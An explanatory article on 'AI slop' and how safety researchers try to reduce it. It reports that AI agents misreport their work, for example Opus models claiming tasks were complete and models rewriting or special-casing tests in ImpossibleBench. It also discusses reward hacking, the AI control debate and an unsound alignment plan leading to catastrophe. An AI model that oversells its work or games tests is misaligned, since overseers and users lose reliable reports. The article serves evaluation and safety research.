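# Ways to reduce AI slop: how they work, and what they do for safety and capabilities

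## What AI slop is and why safety researchers want less of it

AI slop is low-quality text, images, code and other material that people make with generative AI, usually in large amounts and with little effort. The word spread in 2024 as a complaint about clutter on the internet. Since early 2025, some researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have also used it for research and advice from AI systems that looks right but is wrong, and that persuades the people who have to act on it. They consider this kind of slop more dangerous than the clutter.

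### The word and its meanings

The term "slop" caught on by analogy with spam. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took the comparison from a Twitter post and added that much AI-generated content is not slop, just as some promotional mail is not spam. He used the word for material that someone generates without thought and pushes on people who did not ask for it. His example was an AI-generated travel guide in which Microsoft listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see attraction. Willison has since shortened the definition to "unrequested and unreviewed" in *41 posts tagged “slop”*, a running collection of cases on his website.

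Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines slop as "digital content of low quality", usually made in quantity with AI. The legal scholars Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in Solove's *What's AI Slop?* (2026), say that slop takes little effort to make, puts a disproportionate burden on whoever receives it, and tends to degrade the field it enters. These are matters of degree, so an output can be more or less sloppy.

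Safety researchers use "slop" a little differently, to mean AI output that passes a quick look but is wrong, empty or incomplete. As in the popular sense, the output looks better than it is. But neither of Willison's adjectives applies when a laboratory asks a model for a safety plan, because the laboratory has requested the output and will review it. A single document can also be enough to do the damage.

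Even so, the word "slop" covers faults that need different remedies. The most obvious fault is false statements. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from another company, and according to Willison, nobody on the owner's side had reviewed it. Checking the titles in a library catalogue would have revealed the error in minutes.

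Work that only looks finished is harder to catch. A high-school science teacher, in a post that Willison reproduces, described a meeting where a colleague showed AI-generated slides for their first lesson. Almost everyone agreed to use them after a quick scan, although the slides lacked important material that the students would be tested on. That material could have been missing even if every sentence on the slides was true. To notice the omission, a reader has to know what should be there, and people often turn to an AI system because they don't know.

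Slop can also be generic text, which may contain no errors. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, began receiving many odd submissions in late 2022. A typical one opened in "the year 2250-something", with the Earth's environment collapsing and three scientists trying to save it. He received dozens of versions, according to a *New York* magazine article that Solove excerpts, and in February 2023 he temporarily closed submissions. A single story like this is merely dull, and an editor sees the problem only after reading many of them. The writer Colin Fraser has described slop as "collapsing to the mode", where the mode is the most common value in a distribution.

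These faults often occur together (the teacher also complained that the slides repeated the same few sentences), but fixing one may not fix the others. A model that stops inventing books may still produce only half a lesson, and one that writes fresher prose may invent more books than before. Safety researchers worry mostly about false claims and unfinished work.

### How models learn and who grades them

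Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers run a model over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently. But pretraining rewards it for predicting likely text, which is often true, but not always. A false sentence that resembles what people usually write can score better than a true one that nobody has written before.

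Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones more often. The score is the algorithm's only information about the quality of the work, so anything the grader misses has no effect on the score, and training also reinforces qualities that wrongly impress the grader.

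In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgements of which answer in a pair is better. People cannot read the millions of outputs that training requires, so developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which replaces the human raters. It gives higher scores to answers that a person would probably prefer. The reward model reproduces the raters' errors and also makes new ones.

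Verifiable rewards use a program instead of human opinion to score a model's work, so eloquence doesn't affect the score. The program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check for the expected results. But a test covers only what its designers thought of, and a model can pass it in a way they didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Both human ratings and verifiable rewards can therefore teach a model to make its work look successful at the expense of actually succeeding. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking.

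How well any of this works depends on how hard the task is to check. A sum has one answer, and a program can check it at once. Software may pass its tests today but break when someone tries to extend it next year. Checking a literature review requires knowing the literature about as well as the author should have. No program can settle whether a research plan is good, and experts may disagree about it for a long time. For tasks like this, a developer has to choose between a grader that tends to reward work that only looks good and no grader at all.

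### A catastrophe without deception

The task that most worries safety researchers is alignment research, which is among the hardest to check. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and several AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the research on it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the independent researcher John Wentworth described how this could go wrong.

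Wentworth was criticising a research programme called AI control, whose proponents design safeguards meant to hold even when a model deliberately works against its developers, which they call scheming. He argued that scheming by the first very useful AI systems makes up a fairly small part of the total risk. For simplicity, he divided the future into two stages, an early AI of roughly human ability and a later superintelligence. He assumed that the superintelligence would kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone had solved its alignment beforehand. His central scenario runs as follows.

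1. A laboratory builds the early AI and notices that it can greatly speed up research, both on making AI more capable and on alignment.
2. The laboratory's alignment team asks this AI how to align a superintelligence.
3. The AI produces a proposal that looks fine at first glance and does not work.
4. The team cannot try the proposal out, because the only full test is to build a superintelligence, and a failed test could be fatal. Nor do the team members have much experience to judge it by, since their work so far has dealt with much weaker systems.
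5. Believing the problem solved, the laboratory puts the proposal into practice and lets its AI systems improve themselves. By the time anyone sees the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct.

In Wentworth's scenario, nobody deceives anyone. The early AI need not have goals of its own, and the researchers can act in good faith throughout. In most engineering, a plausible but bad design fails in testing and the engineers learn from the failure, but the laboratory in this scenario has no such failure to learn from until the end.

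Obvious precautions do not save the team in his variants of the story. If the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work, they may get arguments with subtle holes, because an argument that satisfies them is much easier to find than a real solution. If someone examines the AI's internals and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, the proposal may still fail. The AI may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear, and give clever reasons why the team's favourite ideas will succeed.

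Some of the variants could happen even with a model that never produced slop. In one, the laboratory's leaders want the alignment team mainly for appearances. In another, a large organisation weakens a sound solution until it no longer works.

Wentworth ranks the dangers by judgement and offers no calculation. He accepts 2 to 20 per cent as a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully, and says that most of the risk lies elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, commented that the post described the limits of control reasonably well. He still thought control deserved about a fifth of all safety research, because stopping early systems from sabotaging their developers seemed good to him in almost any future. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, and had not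 yet argued it out. Even if Wentworth is wrong about that, the case for reducing slop holds as long as the path he describes carries a substantial share of the risk.

### Proofs that convince and do not hold

Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025) found the scenario plausible and asked how it should affect which research people choose to do. Part of his evidence was his own frustration with using language models in his work on mathematical theories of rational agents. When he described a technical problem to a model and asked for a solution, he got a plausible-looking proof, but on close reading he found that one of its steps assumed what it was supposed to prove. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while. Proofs from OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, looked more convincing, and he took longer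 to find their flaws.

This puzzled him, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a system that can check steps ought to be able to produce only valid ones. His explanation was that models strongly tend to produce convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflict, and that current training methods bring this out. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one researcher's experience, without measurements, on problems at the edge of what the models could do. But the explanation is consistent with training against a grader who can be impressed by a convincing wrong answer.

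It also concerns models from 2024, and AI has advanced a long way in mathematics since then. In February 2026, the organisers of a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. But the fault has not gone away. In the 2026 post *What comes with cheap math?*, a researcher who models trust in AI mathematically credits Claude Opus 4.8 with a "tipping point" in usefulness, yet also reports several big gaps between what the model claimed in English and what it had verified in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Mathematics is also a favourable case because Lean exists, whereas nobody has a comparable tool for checking alignment plans.

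Demski expected users to take longer to discover the faults in AI tools, in some cases months or years. He was extrapolating from watching a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, but grew less excited as the hours passed and eventually decided that its makers had tuned it for the examples people try first.

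A commenter objected to this scenario by asking why, if the early AI's alignment ideas are slop, its ideas for improving itself would be any better. Demski replied that a laboratory can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement and discard the failures, but long-term effects are much harder to test. An AI could therefore be good at raising next month's scores without being able to foresee what its changes lead to, and the improvements that seemed to work would cause trouble later.

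From this Demski drew his main claim, that safety researchers and capabilities researchers (those who work to make AI systems more powerful) share an interest in getting rid of slop. Many safety researchers keep results quiet if the results might also speed up AI in general. Demski thought this could be a mistake for research on reducing slop. He argued that if a laboratory is going to build superintelligence anyway, it should do so with models that assess their own safety proposals realistically, and researchers who know how to build such models should tell the laboratory. He had in mind models that reason coherently, for instance by applying what they know in one context to another. He called the argument conjectural. Critics immediately objected that such research is dual-use, because whatever makes AI less sloppy also makes it more powerful.

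Demski conceded that his case assumes to some extent that it is much better for an early AI to say "I don't know" than to give a convincing non-solution. That is true only if the lab would treat the admission as a reason to slow down. He agreed that if the lab's leaders were so confident that they would press on regardless, sharing almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

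The remedies that researchers have proposed intervene at different points between the training of a model and the use of its work:

- evaluations that tell real quality from apparent quality;
- rewards for admitting doubt and failure;
- training signals for work that is hard to grade;
- methods that make a model's beliefs consistent with one another;
- checks on outputs before anyone relies on them;
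- measures against generic and repetitive text.

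## Why training produces work that looks better than it is

Confident wording, tidy formatting and a long list of completed steps can impress a grader, whether or not the work is good. The grader and the task determine how much training strengthens these features compared with quality.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model writes 100 answers to a question and a grader keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer has a quality Q and an appearance A. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also independent, so good answers look no better on average than bad ones. The grader gives each answer the score

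S = Q + wA,

where w is the weight on appearance. For a perfect grader, w is 0.

The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so S follows a bell curve too, with variance 1 + w². The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, which makes the average winning score 2.51 × √(1 + w²). Part of that score comes from quality and part from appearance. Among answers with a given score s, the average quality is s × Cov(Q, S) / Var(S), a standard result for normal variables, and here it equals s / (1 + w²). Putting in the winning score gives:

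- expected quality of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + w²)
- expected appearance of the winner = 2.51 × w / √(1 + w²)

A perfect grader choosing among 100 answers picks one about 2.5 units better than average. A grader that weighs quality and appearance equally picks one about 1.8 units above average in each. If the grader gives appearance double weight, its pick is only 1.1 units better than average but looks 2.2 units better. More candidates would raise both numbers without changing their ratio. That grader would need roughly 50 million answers to find the quality that a perfect one finds among 100.

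Even so, it does better than picking an answer at random. Selection never lowers quality in this example because Q and A are independent. In practice they can conflict. For example, an honest note that part of the work is missing makes a report better but makes it look worse. If quality and appearance have a correlation of −0.5, the grader that gives appearance double weight picks answers that are no better on average than random ones. With a stronger negative correlation, it picks answers that are worse than average.

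The example also assumes that quality varies as much as appearance. On a task near the limit of a model's ability, all 100 attempts may be about equally bad and still differ in how convincing they are. If quality varies only a fifth as much as appearance, picking the attempt that scores highest with a grader that counts both equally gains about 0.1 units of quality and nearly 2.5 of appearance. The assumption of a normal distribution also matters when selection is severe. If extremely good appearance is more common than a normal distribution predicts, the highest-scoring attempts rank where they do almost entirely because of appearance.

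Training repeats the selection many times, which makes a consistent bias worse than random error. In a single round, random grading errors lower the quality of the selected work as much as an equally strong bias towards confident wording. Over many rounds, the random errors largely cancel out because they favour different features each time. The bias rewards confident wording in every round, so the model learns to produce it.

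### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's work look better to real people than it is. They trained two models, both small by the standards of 2024. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check human judgements against them.

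They chose training rewards that imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they tried two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments on this task. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the human evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

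After the models were trained, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and the students could run the programs on their own test cases. The models' true accuracy barely changed, but approval increased in every setting, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers.

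| Setting | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' work as before, or slightly more, so they had not become careless. But the reading model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and the programming model wrote code whose structure was hard to follow. One of its incorrect programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its structure was clear enough for people to find the error.

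Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted grew far less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

But the reading half of the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each story off after about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When the researchers repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

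They then gave the full stories to the reward model and to a newer model, which reasoned before answering. Its accuracy increased from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they took the stories away again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They had the resources to rerun only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They pointed out that popular training software often truncates text, and said that a reward model that isn't shown the story represents a person who has no time to read it. This setup is a fair way to study weak supervision, but the original paper had presented it as standard practice.

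Both sets of results fit the worked example. Without the story, the model had little control over the quality of its answers and the reward model could not detect differences in quality, so training could only make the answers more persuasive. With the story, correct answers got higher reward. The original reading figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, although training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect, but nobody has rerun the experiment.

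### What Greenblatt saw in Claude Opus

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes similar behaviour in much stronger models. He had been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as agents, which run commands and edit files on their own for long periods. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and said it had finished. It tended to skip the difficult parts whose absence was least obvious. Its summaries listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out the rest.

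Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's summary described the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility with earlier versions. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, received error messages and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

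Opus 4.5 also often stopped before finishing a task as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and sometimes well before. When a reviewer model flagged missing work, it sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger context window. He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had also started giving it harder tasks. He almost never saw either model express doubt about its own work.

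He guesses that reinforcement learning on poorly graded tasks taught the models to do this. A grader that cannot check every part of a task will penalise a visible failure more than an omission the model doesn't mention. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, for instance by penalising length. He does not think the models were deliberately planning to deceive, and compares the behaviour to motivated reasoning.

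He also says the models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, which programs can do little to help grade. He suspects this fault has partly different causes.

All of this is one experienced user's impression. Greenblatt notes that his workloads are unusual because the tasks are very hard and the agents run for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. Others had told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks.

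### Later measurements

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built on Greenblatt's idea and gave twelve newer models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each job involved at least 100 files, all of which fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the model.

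By that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Even Claude Opus 5, which had the best record, claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent when they opened every file.

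These rates come from long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus.

The best figures for everyday work come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). They checked 435 reports from real sessions between software developers and coding agents, and 37 per cent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which the agents had all admitted or corrected after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. Overselling is therefore common well outside Greenblatt's workloads, and it persists in newer models.

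Neither study tests his explanation of the cause. A laboratory could test it by training two copies of a model on the same hard-to-check tasks. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second copy's grader would also compare the report with a full record of the work. If the first copy then oversold its work more on new tasks, the grading would be the cause. The closest published evidence is weaker. Wen's team made a similar comparison with small models, and according to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

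### Learned habit or lack of ability

A simpler explanation is that the models are not yet good enough at the work or at judging it. A model that drops a constraint from a hard problem without saying so may not have understood why the constraint was there. Greenblatt often could not tell which explanation applied.

Several of the cases Yang and colleagues collected look like honest mistakes. One agent announced that it had fixed a database, but its new code threw away every command it was supposed to run. The agent apparently discovered this only after the user reported the same errors again. Smyth and colleagues noticed something similar when they asked a model to approve a flawed mathematical proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step correctly, which suggests that it recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one in the file.

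In a follow-up experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth's team found no sign that more capable models report their work more honestly, as we would expect if a lack of ability explained all the misreporting. Once a model had missed some files, it was about equally likely to present its review as complete, however capable it was. Each model also had a record of its own actions in its context window. But keeping track of which of several hundred files one has opened is itself a skill, so the result doesn't rule out a lack of ability as the full explanation.

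Greenblatt's best evidence for a learned habit is that the models usually told the truth when he asked. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all his instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. It apparently had this information but had not reported it. But the question may have prompted a new check, or the model may have taken it as a hint that something was wrong. Greenblatt notes that asking an AI to look for problems sometimes made it assume there was one. Asking the same question of models that had finished the work would help distinguish these explanations.

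The two explanations can also both be true, because weak ability can make bad incentives worse. When a task is so hard that a model's attempts differ little in quality, training can improve almost nothing but their appearance, as the worked example shows. This would explain why Greenblatt saw the most trouble on the hardest tasks.

If the habit is learned, models may have learned it without fooling a grader. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Rewarding the work and rewarding the claim to have done it would then have had the same effect in training, and the difference would appear only when a user set a longer or duller job. A better grader would not fix this unless the training tasks also became harder.

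When an agent doesn't report gaps in its work, I think the cause is more likely a learned habit than inability, because models often have the relevant facts and leave them out.

 

There is much less evidence for the conceptual tasks on which Greenblatt's models barely seemed to try. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* offers two explanations, neither of which involves trying to impress a grader. Models may not try hard in areas that are hard to check, or they may try but lack a useful sense of what good work looks like, because training gave them so little feedback in those areas. In the second case, a perfectly honest model would report that it had failed, but its user would still have no research plan.

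## Evaluations that separate real quality from apparent quality

Before a company releases a model, its developers run the model on sets of tasks called evaluations, or benchmarks when many developers use the same set. They use the scores to compare training methods, keep the one that scores best and choose which candidate model to release. Unlike a training reward, the score doesn't adjust the model directly. This is the same kind of selection as in the worked example, applied to whole models instead of single answers. If two training methods earn the same score but one produces more unfinished work, developers who look only at the score have no reason to choose the other. An evaluation reduces slop when work that only looks good scores lower than work that is good.

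### Automatic tests and expert reviewers

Coding benchmarks usually grade with unit tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, a model reads the description of a problem in a public software project and writes a patch (a change to the project's code). The patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. But the project's maintainers also care whether others can read the code and build on it.

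METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's patches passed all the hidden tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that a project could have merged (added to its code) without further work. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

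Four patches are too few to measure the gap, and METR's staff had to judge them on the projects' behalf. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

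The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model whose patches they accepted 34 per cent of the time scored 50 per cent. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers turned down roughly half of the patches that had passed. Some of the rejected patches had untidy code, while others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem.

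Higher test scores did not always come with a similar rise in acceptable patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code quality. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the share of acceptable patches. METR considers this gap weak evidence, because most of it disappears when only models that led the field at their release are counted.

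The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while human developers revise their patches after review. Better instructions might have prevented some of the untidy code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

### Scoring the same work twice

In 2026, a developer who was improving a language-model spam filter asked a coding assistant to write new example messages for the filter's instructions. The assistant instead copied messages from the filter's test set. This raised the test score, but the score no longer measured how well the filter would do on new messages.

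The developer proposed scoring such tasks twice. The first score uses a measure that a user would normally rely on, such as the share of test messages that the filter sorts correctly. The second uses a measure that is hard to satisfy without doing the work, such as the share the filter sorts correctly among messages the assistant has never seen. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the success is only apparent.

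In the notation of the worked example, a scorer that gives weight to appearance gives Q + wA and a perfect one gives Q, so the difference is wA, the part of the score that comes from appearance. If the stricter scorer also gives appearance a smaller weight v, the difference is (w − v)A. If both scorers give appearance the same weight, the difference is zero, however bad the work is.

The developer tried the spam-filter task on four models, 20 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and mentioned it in two, and Qwen3-coder did so in 15 runs without mentioning it. When the developer pointed out the copying, Qwen3-coder supplied test messages again in four cases and Gemini in one.

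The trial covered only one task, and a model that copies in 14 per cent of all runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of not copying in any of 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote examples that closely followed the pattern of the test messages, but the count covered only one form of cheating and did not include these. More importantly, the developer never ran the resulting filters on fresh messages, so the trial did not measure the gap that the method is meant to reveal.

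METR's studies come closer, using unit tests as the easy scorer and people as the strict one. They also show why the method needs a comparison with honest human work. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches too, and without that figure METR would have blamed the models for rejections caused by the maintainers' ordinary strictness.

A version that takes less work compares what an agent claims with a program's record of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this for 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated customer service. The share of failures that the agent presented as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for a preview version of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was 45 per cent in airline tasks and 48 per cent in retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result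 independently. Perhaps agents claim success less often when someone can contradict them, although the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If nobody can do a task honestly, every success is false, so a strict scorer is unnecessary. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks. In one version, they changed a single expected result so that it contradicted the task description. In the other, they kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicted it. They told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

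GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one result had been altered, but only 2.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result needed to pass, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return two different results for the same input. In one case, GPT-5 redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to any text.

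Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for a human reduced its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. A developer can therefore improve a model's score a great deal just by rewording the instructions.

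Later models still cheat on such tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when its instructions warned against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without the warning and 37.5 per cent with it.

The method tests whether a model fakes success on tasks it cannot complete, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's work on tasks it can complete. It is also hard to apply to conceptual research, because an evaluator can be sure that a research problem has no solution only if someone has proved it, and a capable model may be able to reproduce the proof.

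### One model, three results

When a model cheats on an ordinary task, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. In some runs the model submitted partial work with hidden code that exposed the secret tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

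| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, and leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

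The usual rule is the most useful for someone who wants the work done, because a task on which the model cheated is still undone. But 11.3 hours may be too low for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Even an honest model gets a misleading score if the tests are wrong. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the tests required details that the task description left out. One test called a function named "get_annotation", so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.

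OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human patch, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks, so the models must have seen these in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included an unstated requirement that it had memorised from the project's release notes. Flaws had accidentally made these tasks almost impossible, so they exposed memorisation that an ordinary task would have hidden.

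The audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and to overlook tests that accept bad work, which let slop through. The audit also bears on METR's maintainer study, which counted any patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. METR had checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one where the tests rejected a good patch. If such cases are more common, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

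OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks.

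This time, the audit did find tests that covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in a review that relied mostly on AI agents. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other.

Benchmarks can contain many errors even when they use mathematics problems with definite answers, which should be easier to grade. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 per cent contained errors. In May 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In June it released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems by repairing 135 and removing 12.

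According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, the corrections raised the models' scores but barely changed their ranking. A faulty benchmark can thus be good enough for choosing between two models and still misrepresent what either can do. That matters for safety because OpenAI uses such scores when it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

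Low scores need checking too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 computer tasks that no agent had solved and found that only 78 were probably sound and still unsolved. The others needed repair, removal or more evidence.

### Models as judges

Developers often ask another language model to judge work that no program can grade. These judges have known biases and may favour whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, their own writing, or a confident tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites rough estimates from earlier work of 5 to 15 per cent for the effect of position, 10 to 20 per cent for length, and 10 to 25 per cent for a preference for the judge's own model family. These figures vary with the model and the task.

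Position bias is the easiest to remove, since an evaluator can show each pair of answers in both orders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it had almost disappeared in the five 2026 language models it tested as judges. But all five still had a length-related bias, and an answer's emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. Judges that also process images may be more biased. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), many of them still changed their verdict when the order changed, and they were even more susceptible to padding.

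AI judges can be right to prefer longer answers, because complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges were rewarding completeness or just length by padding some answers with filler and cutting necessary material from others. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler and still preferred the complete answers, whereas the Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers regardless of content. Correcting scores for length would help with the Gemini and Llama judges, but it could also penalise a report for including necessary material.

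Self-preference is harder to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different developer.

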